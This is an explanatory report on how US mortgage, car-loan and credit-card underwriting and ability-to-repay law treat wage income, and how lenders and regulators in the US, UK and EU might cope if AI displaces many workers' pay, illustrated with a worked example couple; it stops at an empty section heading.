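# How household credit underwriting would cope if AI makes wage income unreliable

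## How lenders judge whether a household can repay

In household credit underwriting, a lender decides whether to lend to a person or family, how much, and at what price. It bases the decision on evidence about the borrower and about any collateral, which is property the lender may take and sell if the borrower stops paying. For most households, the main evidence is a job. A family usually repays a mortgage from wages over as long as thirty years. The lender can't predict wages that far ahead, so it looks at the last year or two of pay and assumes that similar pay will continue.

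Artificial intelligence (AI) has put that assumption in doubt because it can now do a growing share of the office work that many borrowers do for a living. US unemployment is about 4% in late 2026, so a fall in labor income that hits many borrowers at once is still hypothetical. How much it would harm lending depends on how lenders use wages today, and one loan application shows most of that.

### From application to closing

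Suppose a couple wants to buy a house. One earns $6,000 a month before tax and the other earns $4,000. They ask to borrow $400,000 for 30 years at a fixed 6.5%, so the monthly payment would be about $2,528. Property tax and insurance would add $600 a month. They pay $500 a month on other debts and have $15,000 in savings.

The lender checks each of these claims. It verifies income from pay stubs and a W-2, the yearly wage statement that US employers issue. It confirms the job by calling the employer or querying a payroll database, and confirms savings from bank statements. An appraiser estimates what the house is worth. A credit bureau, a company that keeps records of how people repay, supplies a credit score, which is a number, usually between 300 and 850, that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall behind. Lenders regard borrowers with high scores and sound documents as low risk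 and call them prime borrowers. The credit score doesn't include income, so losing a job doesn't change it directly. It will probably stay the same until the borrower takes on more debt or misses a payment.

The lender then works out two ratios. The debt-to-income ratio is monthly debt payments divided by gross monthly income. Mortgage lenders count property tax and insurance as part of the housing payment, so for the couple it is

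(2,528 + 600 + 500) / (6,000 + 4,000) = 36.3%.

The loan-to-value ratio is the loan balance divided by the value of the home. A couple who owe $400,000 on a $500,000 home have a ratio of 80%. Ignoring selling costs, the price could fall by a fifth before they owed more than the home would sell for.

Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, largely determine how high a borrower's debt-to-income ratio can be. Together they buy more than a third of all US mortgages, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organization. Lenders must follow the companies' guides to sell them loans, and many other lenders use the same standards or software. Pew found that federal policy directly influenced about nine in ten home-purchase loans between 2018 and 2024.

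Fannie Mae's *Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) sets the limit at 36% when a person assesses the application, or 45% if the borrower has a good enough credit score and enough reserves (savings left after closing). The limit is 50% when Fannie Mae's own program, Desktop Underwriter, assesses the application. The couple's ratio is slightly over the lowest of these limits and well under the highest. According to Pew, about 87% of the mortgages that lenders made between 2018 and 2024 went through one of four such programs. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter update helps lenders better serve creditworthy borrowers* describes the debt-to-income ratio as one factor among many, and uses the term "risk layering" for several risk factors on the same loan. A ratio of 48% may therefore pass if the rest of the application is strong.

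The rest of the file is usually strong. In Pew's data, people who took out a mortgage in 2024 had an average credit score of 742, a record high. McBride (2026) observed in *Q3 NY Fed Report* that almost no recent mortgages had gone to people with scores below 620, and a significant majority had gone to people above 760. Any change in wages would therefore first affect borrowers whom lenders chose for their clean credit records.

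Price comes last. A lender thinks of each loan as carrying a probability of default, the chance that the borrower stops paying within a set period (usually a year), and a loss given default, the share of the loan that the lender loses if that happens. Multiplying these by the balance gives the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × balance.

Suppose 2% of borrowers like the couple default each year, and the lender loses a quarter of the loan each time, after selling the house. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.25 × $400,000 = $2,000 a year, or 0.5% of the balance. The lender has to recover that from every such borrower through the interest rate or fees, on top of its own cost of funds. Income evidence and the credit score mainly help the lender estimate the probability of default, while the loan-to-value ratio mainly affects the loss given default. The ratio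 also affects the probability of default, since a borrower who loses a job can sell the house and repay if it is worth more than the loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge higher fees for low scores and for high loan-to-value ratios.

### Mortgages, car loans and credit cards

US households owed $19.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's quarterly count (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*). The breakdown below comes from the same count, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026). The last category is the total minus the others.

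| Type of debt | Balance, end of September 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $13.374 trillion | 70.0% |
| Car loans | $1.734 trillion | 9.1% |
| Student loans | $1.656 trillion | 8.7% |
| Credit cards | $1.285 trillion | 6.7% |
| Home equity lines of credit | $0.481 trillion | 2.5% |
| Other | $0.575 trillion | 3.0% |
| Total | $19.105 trillion | 100% |

Nearly three quarters of household debt, counting home equity lines, is secured by a house. Lenders also check income more thoroughly for this debt than for any other consumer borrowing. The payments are large (the couple's housing costs take 31% of their gross pay) and run for decades, and if the couple's pay falls in year four, the lender cannot shorten the loan or raise its fixed rate. So the lender wants proof of income at the start. This strictness is fairly recent. Pew reports that almost 38% of new mortgages in the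 years before the Great Recession of 2007–09 required little or no documentation of income, and that later rules almost eliminated such loans. Federal law now requires a mortgage lender to establish the borrower's ability to repay, meaning whether the borrower can make the payments from income or assets without selling the house.

A car loan is smaller than a mortgage and commonly runs five to seven years. Lenders look at the applicant's credit score and income and the price of the car, but they often accept stated income and ask for pay stubs mainly when the score is weak. They can be less exact because they can repossess a car far faster than they can foreclose on a home. But a car loses value from the first day, so the borrower may owe more than it is worth for much of the loan.

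Credit cards depend least on proof of current pay at approval. Issuers generally take the applicant's word on income and rely on the credit score. They have no collateral, and they charge for the added risk. To use round numbers again for illustration, if 4% of cardholders default in a year and the issuer loses 85% of what they owe, the expected loss is 3.4% of the balance, about seven times the figure for the mortgage above. After approval, the issuer can watch the account month by month and cut the credit limit or refuse new purchases, while a mortgage lender has already paid out the money. But people who lose their pay tend to draw on their cards before the issuer notices. Card standards also change more easily. According to Derby, New York Fed researchers told reporters that lenders had eased them during the pandemic, and a rising share of new cards went to people with lower incomes and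 credit scores.

Student loans stand apart. The federal government makes most of them without any test of income, so wages matter only when repayment begins.

### How a lender decides that a wage will continue

Lenders need to judge a borrower's future pay, but only past pay is easy to document, so the guides rely on a presumption that some income will continue. Fannie Mae's *General Income Information* (2026) requires the lender to show that the income is stable, has a history, and can reasonably be expected to continue. If the income has no end date and the lender has documented its history, the lender may conclude without further documentation that it will continue, "unless there is information to the contrary." If the income has an end date or comes from an account that will run out, the lender must document that it will last at least three years from the date of the loan.

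Freddie Mac uses the same three-year period. *Freddie Mac Guidelines*, a Homebuyer.com page that reprints the relevant part of its guide, classes base pay, bonuses, commissions, overtime and tips as income "likely to continue." The lender must still believe that this income will last three years, but needs no documents to prove it. Freddie Mac's *Selling Updates* (2026) lists kinds of income that do require proof, such as alimony, housing vouchers, fixed trust payments and royalties.

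Lenders therefore treat wages more leniently than income with a known end date. An applicant with a court order for thirty more months of alimony cannot count it, because it will end too soon, but a programmer whose employer can dismiss her next Friday can count her whole salary. Presuming that wages will continue has been reasonable across many borrowers, because in ordinary times most people who have a job keep it or find another at similar pay. But the presumption depends on the state of the labor market, which lenders do not examine when they make it.

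The presumption rests on a short record of work and pay, and the required record is getting shorter. Fannie Mae's *Standards for Employment-Related Income* (2026) calls for a reliable pattern of employment over the latest two years, and accepts less if the borrower has offsetting strengths. Frequent job changes are acceptable if the income stays consistent. If the borrower had a gap in employment in the past twelve months, the lender must look carefully at whether the present job will last. Since June 1, 2026, lenders have needed only one W-2 and a recent pay stub for base pay, instead of two years of W-2s, according to Fannie Mae's *Income Assessment Simplified*. Lenders can also count some pay that the borrower has not yet received. Pennymac's *Fannie Mae Income Assessment Policy Updates*, a lender's summary of the changes, mentions raises from the current employer that take effect within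 60 days of the loan date, and Fannie Mae (2026) lets lenders use the monthly income in a job offer letter.

Lenders stop checking a borrower's income and employment at closing, the day the borrower signs. Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor Documentation Matrix* (2024) includes a last verification of employment within about ten days before that date. If the lender learns before closing that income has dropped, Fannie Mae requires it to recalculate the debt-to-income ratio, and to underwrite the loan again if the ratio has risen beyond a set tolerance.

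The provisions on continuing income suggest that "information to the contrary" means facts about the particular borrower. Freddie Mac gives the example of overtime that the lender knows will stop when a project ends. Fannie Mae similarly requires the lender to use the lower figure when a borrower is moving to a lower salary. A since-withdrawn appendix to the mortgage rules of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, allowed creditors to assume that a wage would continue if the employer confirmed the job and the pay and gave no sign of ending either (CFPB 2020). A forecast that AI will reduce the number of jobs in an occupation is a different sort of information, and nothing in these provisions obliges a lender to use it.

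Lenders also have little reason to do more than the guide requires. A lender that sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac passes on most of the default risk, but may have to buy the loan back if the loan file violates the buyer's guide. Pew calls this "putback" risk. The lender's losses therefore depend mostly on whether the paperwork was right at closing, and much less on whether the borrower still has a job four years later.

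### Four meanings of "unreliable wages"

People who say AI could make wages unreliable may mean different things, and each would affect the couple's loan differently.

Their pay might swing around a steady average. Suppose the larger earner moves from a salary to commissions and earns $4,500 in some months and $7,500 in others. The debt-to-income ratio then moves between about 32% and 43%, but still averages about 36% over a year. Their $15,000 would cover the shortfall for ten bad months in a row. This is a cash-flow problem, and lenders have long dealt with it among the self-employed, whose income they generally average over two years.

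Or one of them might be out of work for a while. If it is the larger earner, income falls to $4,000 a month while debt payments stay at $3,628, a ratio of 91% that leaves $372 before tax and food. The savings equal about four months of debt payments, and unemployment benefits would make them last longer. If the larger earner finds a job at the old pay within a few months, the household avoids default, perhaps with a late payment or two, so the length of unemployment matters more than anything else in the loan file.

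Suppose instead that the larger earner finds work quickly but takes a permanent pay cut, from $6,000 a month to $3,500. The household's income falls by a quarter to $7,500 a month, and its debt-to-income ratio rises to 48%. That is still within Desktop Underwriter's 50% limit, so the couple might even get the same loan if they applied again. But savings can make up for the lost income only temporarily. A smaller payment would help, either because the lender changes the terms or because the couple sells the house and buys a cheaper one.

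The broadest meaning is a falling labor share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of businesses, property and other capital. If the share fell from 60% to 50% and national income stayed the same, total wages would fall by a sixth. If national income also grew by 20%, total wages would not fall, and the owners of capital would collect the entire gain. A one-sixth fall in total wages, spread evenly, would take the couple to about $8,333 a month and a ratio of 44%, which is uncomfortable but payable. If the loss instead fell entirely on one worker in six, those workers would have no wages and the rest would lose nothing. The lender would see very different numbers of defaults in the two cases, even though total wages would be the same.

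The income rules handle swings in income best, because averaging smooths them out. They detect a period without work or a pay cut only if it has begun by the time of the application or, at the latest, by closing. They have no test for the labor share, the portion of national income that goes to workers.

### Individual and common income risk

Lenders can accept that some borrowers will lose their jobs, but they need to know roughly how many. Whether they can know this depends on the kind of risk. Individual income risk is the risk that one borrower loses income independently of others, for example through illness or a quarrel with the boss, while common income risk is the risk that many borrowers lose income together, as in a recession.

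Suppose a lender holds 1,000 mortgages, each with a 2% chance of default in a given year, and that the defaults are independent. On average 20 borrowers default each year, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). A year with 40 defaults would be very rare, and one with 110 would practically never happen.

Now suppose that the borrowers' risks of default rise and fall together. Each has a 1% chance of default in a good year and an 11% chance in a bad one, and there is a 10% chance that any given year is bad. The average default rate is still 2% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%), but the lender will rarely see 20 defaults, because there will be about 10 in a good year and about 110 in a bad one.

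With the $400,000 loans and 25% loss from earlier, each default costs the lender $100,000. A lender that charges 0.5% a year on the $400 million it has lent collects $2 million to cover defaults. When defaults are independent, losses are about $2 million every year, and the charge covers them. When defaults cluster, the lender loses $1 million in a good year and $11 million in a bad one. Nine good years leave a surplus of $9 million, exactly enough to cover the shortfall in one bad year, but only if the lender has kept the surplus and the bad year comes last. This is the main reason lenders need their own capital even when their prices are correct on average.

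The bad year is probably worse than this, because lenders sell the houses they seize at about the same time, when few people can buy. The loss given default therefore rises along with the number of defaults. If it were 40% instead of 25%, the 110 defaults would cost $17.6 million, and nine good years would no longer be enough to cover the loss.

Making more loans reduces only individual risk. A lender with a million independent loans and an expected default rate of 2% can expect 20,000 defaults, give or take 140. If the loans tend to default together, a bad year still brings about 110,000. Lending to people who face different risks does help. If all the borrowers work at one mill, its closure is a common risk, but for a lender with loans across fifty states, the closure affects only a few borrowers and can be treated as individual risk. This works only if the shock leaves some places unaffected.

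Some measures of mortgage risk already allow for a severe downturn. Pew describes an index by the Urban Institute, a think tank, that estimates expected defaults on new home loans. It puts a 90% weight on normal conditions and a 10% weight on a scenario modeled on the run-up to the Great Recession, the same odds as in the example above. Researchers at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, estimated that another crisis of that kind would cause defaults on 18.4% of new loans made in 1997 and 13.5% of those made in 2019. A later update put the figure at 10.4%. These percentages cover a whole crisis, so they are not comparable with the 11% bad year. They do suggest that mortgage lending has become more resilient to a crisis like the Great Recession. It is much harder to say whether it is equally resilient to a lasting fall in wages, because both measures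 base their bad scenario on the Great Recession, and the underwriting programs are also based on past loans.

A small common shock to pay reached the mortgage market in 2026, when a partial shutdown of the federal government stopped the pay of many federal workers at once, for a reason unrelated to any of them. Freddie Mac's *Guidance related to the partial federal government shutdown* (2026) covered interrupted pay, income verification, reserves, and forbearance (a temporary pause or cut in payments). According to FCM TPO's *Fannie and Freddie Temporary Guidance Federal Government Shutdown* (2026), a mortgage lender's summary, lenders that could not get the usual documents could accept a written explanation and confirmation that the borrower still had the job. If the shutdown went on, borrowers who applied from March 16 would have to show at least two months of reserves. The example couple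 would pass, since two months of their housing costs come to about $6,256. Two months of savings is a sensible requirement for people whose employer will start paying them again, but it would be much less useful for someone whose old salary was not coming back.

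## What ability-to-repay law says about future income

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can change their income requirements with a bulletin, as they did during the 2026 shutdown. Federal law imposes a separate test on mortgage lenders, whether or not they plan to sell the loan. Congress created the test in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after many lenders spent years making mortgages without checking income. The CFPB set out the details in Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, and added an official commentary that lenders may rely on.

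### The mortgage rule

The main requirement is in the CFPB's *§ 1026.43 Minimum standards for transactions secured by a dwelling*. By closing, a lender must have made a "reasonable and good faith determination" that the borrower will have a reasonable ability to repay the loan "according to its terms." Home equity lines of credit, reverse mortgages and bridge loans of a year or less fall outside the requirement. For most other home loans, the lender must consider eight things:

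1. the borrower's current or reasonably expected income or assets, leaving out the home itself
2. the borrower's employment status, if the lender relies on income from a job
3. the monthly payment on the new loan
4. the payment on any other loan that the borrower is taking out on the same home at the same time
5. property tax, required insurance and similar housing costs
6. existing debts, alimony and child support
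7. the debt-to-income ratio or the residual income, which is the money left each month after debt payments
8. credit history

The rule sets no threshold for any of these. Each lender decides how much income a debt requires and may revise its standards as the economy changes. But the lender must verify whatever it relies on with third-party records, such as payroll statements or tax transcripts. Those records must be about the individual borrower, so average wages in the area or at the borrower's employer are not enough.

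The CFPB's commentary applies the phrase "reasonably expected" in the first item mostly to income above what the borrower earns now. To count a bonus, the lender can use records of past bonuses. To count the salary from a job that starts after graduation, it can use a written statement from the employer. The commentary requires evidence that pay will rise, but not that current pay will continue. Similarly, the statute lets lenders count expected income only if the borrower is "reasonably assured of receiving" it, and lists current income without that condition.

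The commentary describes what may count as evidence for or against the lender in a later dispute. A long record of on-time payments helps the lender, as do underwriting standards that have historically produced few defaults in bad economic conditions. The lender's case is weaker if it ignored evidence that its standards don't work. A default soon after closing is also often persuasive evidence against the lender, but less so if the borrower suffered a "sudden and unexpected loss of income."

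If a lender breaks the rule, the borrower can sue within three years and recover all the finance charges and fees paid, unless the lender shows that its failure was not material. After three years, the borrower can still raise the breach as a defense to foreclosure, even against a company that bought the loan, but can then recover at most three years of charges. For the couple in the earlier example, three years of interest on $400,000 at 6.5% comes to about $77,000, so a foreclosure that would have cost the lender $100,000 would cost about $177,000 before legal fees.

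### Qualified mortgages

Few lenders want to argue in court about what was reasonable, so Congress created the qualified mortgage, a loan that gives the lender legal protection if it meets set conditions. The loan can't run for more than thirty years, let the balance grow, or carry high upfront fees. Until recently, the general version also required that the borrower's debt-to-income ratio not exceed 43%. A temporary exception covered loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy, and many of those had higher ratios.

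Because the exception was due to expire, the CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2019) invited comments on the whole definition. In December 2020 the agency replaced the 43% limit with a test based on the loan's price, mandatory from October 2022. The lender must still consider the borrower's income, debts and either the debt-to-income ratio or residual income, but no maximum ratio applies.

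The price test compares the loan's annual percentage rate (APR, the interest rate with most fees included) with the average prime offer rate, an estimate of what lenders are offering low-risk borrowers that week. For a first mortgage of ordinary size, the lender gets a safe harbor if the gap is less than 1.5 percentage points, meaning the borrower cannot challenge the ability-to-repay finding. If the gap is at least 1.5 but less than 2.25 points, the lender gets only a presumption of compliance, which the borrower can overturn by showing that, at closing, the household had too little left over to live on. At 2.25 points or more, the loan is not a general qualified mortgage. Smaller loans have wider limits, and the CFPB adjusts the size cutoffs for inflation each year, most recently in its *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z) Annual Threshold Adjustments* (2025).

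Suppose the couple's APR is 6.7% and the average prime offer rate is 6.4%. The gap is 0.3 points, so the lender has a safe harbor. It would have one even if the couple's debt-to-income ratio were 48%, which is above the old limit.

The price test relies on lenders charging riskier borrowers more, which is sensible for individual income risk but can't detect risk common to all incomes. If lenders came to think that all wages were less reliable and added a point to every mortgage, the couple would pay 7.7% and the average would be 7.4%. The gap would still be 0.3 points, so every lender would keep its safe harbor even though every loan was riskier. The gap would widen only if lenders charged some occupations more than others. Lenders that did so would get less legal protection than lenders that charged everyone the same. Charging a programmer an extra 1.3 points would leave the lender with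 a presumption instead of a safe harbor, and an extra 2 points would take the loan outside the definition.

### Credit cards

The credit card rule, in section 1026.51 of Regulation Z, is much narrower. Before opening an account or raising a credit limit, the issuer must consider whether the applicant can make the required minimum payments. It can use the income the applicant reports or an estimate from a statistically sound model.

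The minimum payment is a small part of the debt. On a $10,000 balance at 24% interest, a card that requires 1% of the balance plus interest has a first payment of $300. That would raise the couple's debt-to-income ratio from 36.3% to 39.3%. If they charged nothing more and paid only the minimum, they would still owe about $5,470 after five years. The issuer has to consider income only when it opens the account or raises the limit, however long repayment takes. Ordinary car loans have no comparable federal test.

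### Part-time work and public benefits

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from discounting or excluding income because it comes from part-time work, a pension or an annuity. Lenders may still consider the amount and "probable continuance" of any income. Probable continuance is the closest US credit law comes to a general permission to forecast a borrower's pay.

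The law also forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants because some or all of their income comes from public assistance, including Social Security and unemployment benefits. A lender may still ask how long the applicant will remain eligible, and it can refuse to count unemployment benefits that will run out in four months.

The commentary to Regulation B also requires lenders to judge the reliability of part-time pay, alimony, retirement benefits and public assistance from the applicant's actual circumstances, not from statistics about a group. The list leaves out ordinary full-time wages, probably because lenders were discounting other kinds of income when Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s. Oddly, a lender that discounted bookkeepers' pay because of a forecast about bookkeeping would now conflict with this commentary if the applicant worked part-time,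 but not if the applicant worked full-time.

### Must a lender consider that AI may end the job?

The safe harbor keeps this question out of court for most mortgages. It matters for loans that are outside the qualified-mortgage definition or have only the presumption, and for lenders trying to work out what regulators expect. A borrower's lawyer might argue as follows:

1. A lender must determine that the borrower will be able to repay the loan according to its terms, which can run for thirty years.
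2. If the application or records show that the borrower's ability to repay will change after closing, the lender must consider the change.
3. The application states the borrower's occupation, and AI is likely to eliminate many jobs in that occupation.
4. The application therefore shows a coming change, and the lender must consider it.

The first premise is right about the length of the loan, but the lender determines ability to repay only once, at closing, and its determination only has to be reasonable. The second premise nearly restates the CFPB's commentary. The third premise is a factual claim about AI that a court might or might not accept.

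At least for now, an applicant's occupation alone does not require a lender to anticipate a loss of pay. Under the commentary, a later change that "cannot be reasonably anticipated from the consumer's application or the records" is irrelevant to whether the lender complied, and one example given is a large drop in income after a job loss. A lender must, however, consider an applicant's plan to retire within twelve months or to move from full-time to part-time work. Both are facts about one person that appear in the file. An occupation only places the applicant in a group, and the lender would need a forecast from another source to predict that this applicant will lose pay.

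The CFPB itself took a step of this kind in its 2026 *Statement on Ability to Repay and Immigration Status*, which applied from June 8 and reminded lenders that removal from the United States could cut off a borrower's income. As printed in the Federal Register, most of the statement repeats the existing commentary: lenders must consider immigration status if the file indicates that it will change the borrower's ability to repay, "just as they must consider anything else in the application or records." But the CFPB also wrote that a lender may regard an applicant without lawful status as subject to removal in light of the administration's stated policy. That inference combines a fact in the file with information from outside it. A borrower's lawyer could argue that combining an occupation with a good forecast is the same kind of inference. The statement doesn't specify how likely a loss of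 income has to be before lenders must consider it.

The comparison is useful but limited, because someone without permission to work can lose the right to earn any wages in the country, while a displaced programmer can look for another job. Regulation B allows lenders to consider immigration status but has no such provision about occupation. In the same statement, which is guidance without legal force, the CFPB wrote that card issuers need not predict whether income will continue unless they have specific information about it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Policy Update* (2026), on a law firm's blog, reports that a senior CFPB adviser told lenders to be mindful of their ability-to-repay obligations when documents raise doubts about immigration status. It criticizes the CFPB for raising a compliance problem without explaining how to deal with it.

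If a programmer applies for a mortgage just after a respected institute forecasts that half of all programming jobs will disappear within five years, the lender has no duty to consider the forecast, because it is not in the application or the records. It may still do so, because the rule leaves underwriting standards to lenders. But if the lender buys a score that rates occupations by their risk from AI and puts it in the file, the score arguably becomes one of the records, and the lender would then have to explain why it ignored a bad one. This gives a cautious lender a reason not to buy such a score.

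In the second case, the larger earner's employer announces that it will replace 10% of its staff with AI within six months, without naming anyone. The couple's ratio has a 90% chance of staying at 36.3% and a 10% chance of rising to 91%. Averaging the outcomes lowers their expected income from $10,000 to $9,400 a month and gives a ratio of 38.6%, which looks harmless but is not a ratio the couple will ever have. The lender has no clear duty to consider a press report that is never added to the file. If it calls to verify the job and learns that the borrower's whole team is closing, it must consider the news, because it has to make a record of employment information that it obtains by phone.

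News of a coming layoff usually arrives late. Federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Buying a house commonly takes a month or two from application to closing, so a mortgage lender will learn of the notice only if the borrower is applying at about that time. If a borrower closes in January and gets the notice in March, the ability-to-repay rule does not require the lender to consider it.

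The third case is a redundancy notice in the file, a letter telling the borrower that the job will end on a certain date. This is nearly identical to the retirement example, and the lender must consider it. The lender can still approve the loan if the household's remaining income and savings are enough, or if the borrower has a written offer for another job. If the larger earner got such a letter, the couple would not pass on income alone.

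The law might take a slower route to making lenders account for a borrower's occupation. Under the commentary, a lender's disregard of evidence that its standards "are not effective at determining consumers' repayment ability" may count against it. Suppose a lender's own records showed that borrowers in some occupation were defaulting at three times the usual rate because their jobs had gone. If the lender kept counting their salaries as before, a borrower could point to those records, and the loss of income would be harder to call "unexpected." The records concern the lender's standards rather than one application, so this argument avoids the gap in the fourth premise. But under the commentary, these considerations are relevant factors, not requirements, and they would start to matter only after many borrowers had defaulted.

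### Occupation as evidence

The main argument for a lender to consider occupation, even when it has no duty to, is accuracy. Suppose borrowers in one occupation default twice as often as everyone else, so the expected loss on a $400,000 loan is $4,000 a year for them and the earlier $2,000 for the rest. If the risky occupation makes up a tenth of borrowers and everyone pays the same price, each pays $2,200, which is $200 a year too much for the safer borrowers. If it makes up 40%, they pay $800 too much, and some of them will find a cheaper lender that avoids the risky group. Using the evidence early could also spare people from loans they can't repay.

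Accuracy is also the weak point of AI exposure scores. They measure which tasks AI could do, not who will lose a job, and two people with the same job title may have very different prospects. A lender that turns someone down must also state the specific reasons. It would be hard to justify rejecting a paralegal because of her occupation when her pay has never fallen, and she could do nothing about that reason except change careers.

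Penalizing applicants for their occupation raises a fair-lending objection because demographic groups are not evenly distributed across occupations. Women hold about nine in ten US secretarial and administrative assistant jobs, so a penalty on that occupation would fall mainly on women. Lenders used to discount the earnings of young wives on the theory that they would have children and stop working. Regulation B now forbids lenders from using assumptions or aggregate statistics about how likely applicants are to do so. It has no such ban for occupation, which suggests that lenders may consider it, but the history shows why regulators might be suspicious.

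The legal risk of using occupation in underwriting depends largely on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be illegal if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the lender can't justify it or could have met the same need with less harm. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove this doctrine from Regulation B. It issued a final rule covering disparate impact on May 1, 2026, effective in July, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, another law-firm blog. The rule lowers the federal risk but doesn't end it. Deliberately using a job title as a stand-in for sex or race is still illegal, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. States also have their own laws, and Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2026), a trade newsletter, reported warnings from industry lawyers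 in November that states were applying theirs more aggressively.

A lender that ignores occupation faces almost no legal risk today, but one that uses it may have to defend a lawsuit and may lose its safe harbor if it charges more. Most lenders will therefore probably ignore occupation until their losses force them to change.

### Where US reform stands

Current reform is about the cost of complying with the rule. In Executive Order 14393 of March 13, 2026 (*Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told the CFPB to consider easing the ability-to-repay and qualified-mortgage requirements for banks with less than $100 billion in assets. One option is a broader safe harbor for portfolio loans, which a bank keeps instead of selling. He also asked regulators to consider having examiners focus less on paperwork and more on how effective a lender's ability-to-repay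 policies are.

A portfolio safe harbor would make the legal question about AI matter even less for these banks. They might have more reason to consider whether a borrower's income will last, though, because a bank that keeps a loan takes the loss if that income stops. In its response to the CFPB's strategic plan, the Mortgage Bankers Association objects that smaller banks make less than 20% of mortgages and asks for relief that covers other lenders too (MBA 2026).

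The CFPB has acted on only part of the order. Its *Request for Information Regarding Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, which was open for comment until August 10, covers disclosure forms, the borrower's right to cancel a refinancing, and reverse mortgages. None of its 22 questions, as described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues RFI on TRID Rule, Rescission and Reverse Mortgages* (2026), is about ability to repay.

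The CFPB's regulatory agenda, released on July 6, moved its review of the ability-to-repay and qualified-mortgage rules from a long-term item to the "pre-rule" stage, with some activity expected in August 2026 (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). This stage can produce a request for comments but doesn't commit the CFPB to anything. It is doubtful that the executive order prompted the move, although the blog says it probably did. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that this was the delayed agenda for fall 2025 and described where things stood on January 13, two months before the order.

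By mid-November there was no sign of a proposal on ability to repay. The headlines in Inside Mortgage Finance's November 16 newsletter included a nearly finished mortgage servicing rule and the expected confirmation of Brian Johnson as CFPB director, but nothing on the subject. None of the changes under discussion would require lenders to look further ahead at a borrower's income.

### The UK and the EU

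British mortgage lenders have a somewhat wider duty. Chapter 11.6 of MCOB, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) mortgage rulebook, requires a lender to take account of future changes in income and spending if it knows, or should reasonably know, from information obtained during the application that they "will, or are likely to" happen during the loan. Examples in the FCA's guidance include retirement and a known redundancy.

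The US commentary refers to signs that there "will be" a change, while the British rule also covers "likely" changes, so a British lender would have to consider some changes that an American lender could leave out. The difference matters little for the employer replacing a tenth of its staff, because a 10% chance of job loss is not "likely" on any ordinary reading. It could matter a great deal if the borrower's team had an 80% chance of closing. In both countries the information has to come through the application, so a general forecast about programmers would probably not trigger the duty in Britain either.

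British lenders generally have to test whether a borrower could still pay if interest rates rose as markets expect, with a minimum increase built in, unless the rate is fixed for at least five years. They have no equivalent test for wages, partly because there are daily market prices for future interest rates but none for an occupation's future pay. But the interest-rate test shows that a regulator can require a test against a common shock without asking lenders to predict what will happen to each borrower.

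The FCA has moved toward easier access in its recent review of its mortgage rules. In July 2025 it made it simpler for borrowers to shorten a loan or switch lenders without a full affordability check. In a discussion paper the month before, it had asked, among other things, whether the rules served people with variable incomes well.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, covers most non-mortgage consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" plans. It requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to lend only if the borrower is likely to meet the obligations as agreed. This test covers the whole loan, so it is stricter than the US credit card test. If a lender uses automated processing, the borrower can ask for a human review and an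 explanation, and this right would apply if a model marked them down for their occupation. The directive does not specify how far ahead a lender must assess a borrower's wages.

A separate 2014 directive covers EU mortgages. Its preamble calls for reasonable allowance for future events, such as lower income when a loan runs into retirement. The European Banking Authority went further in its 2020 guidelines on loan origination, asking lenders to test how borrowers would cope with negative events, including a drop in income. For the couple, a 20% pay cut would raise the debt-to-income ratio from 36.3% to 45.4%. A lender can do this calculation in seconds without any view about AI, but US law doesn't require it.

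## What happens to loan payments when wages stop

Lenders rarely check a mortgage borrower's pay again after closing, so they usually learn of a job loss from a missed payment. Whether the borrower misses one depends on the household's budget. Suppose the larger earner in the example couple loses the $6,000 job a year or two after closing. The other job still brings in $4,000 a month. Debt payments take $3,628, and food, transport and everything else cost $3,500. Leaving out tax and unemployment benefits, the monthly shortfall is

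(3,628 + 3,500) − 4,000 = $3,128.

Their $15,000 in savings lasts 4.8 months, so they come up $640 short in the fifth.

The shortfall happens to equal their housing cost, so their budget would balance if they stopped paying for the house and kept paying for everything else. Skipping every other debt would save only $500 a month. Unless they find more income or sell the house, the mortgage is the only bill big enough to close the gap.

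### Three accounts of mortgage default

Economists disagree about why people stop paying a mortgage. On the strategic account, they stop because they are underwater, meaning they owe more than the house is worth. Someone who owes $400,000 on a $300,000 house might gain by walking away, even with a steady job, if the lender cannot or does not pursue the remaining $100,000. On the cash-flow account, people stop because a job loss, an illness or a divorce has left them without enough money, whatever the house is worth. On the double-trigger account, people stop only when both problems occur at once, because a borrower who loses a job can sell a house that is worth more than the loan, and an underwater borrower will keep paying while the wages last.

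If most defaults are strategic, a fall in wages matters mainly through its effect on house prices, so lenders should watch those. If default takes a double trigger, a large down payment protects the lender well as long as house prices hold up. If the cash-flow account is right, lost wages lead to missed payments even when house prices are stable, and the down payment mostly limits what the lender loses afterwards.

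Mortgage records don't show what borrowers earn after closing, so it has been hard to tell which account is right. Researchers often used the local unemployment rate instead, which is a poor guide to whether a particular borrower has lost a job. The local rate predicted default only weakly, and many took this as a sign that strategic default was common. Estimates of the strategic share of defaults in the Great Recession ranged from 30% to 70%.

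### Evidence from bank accounts

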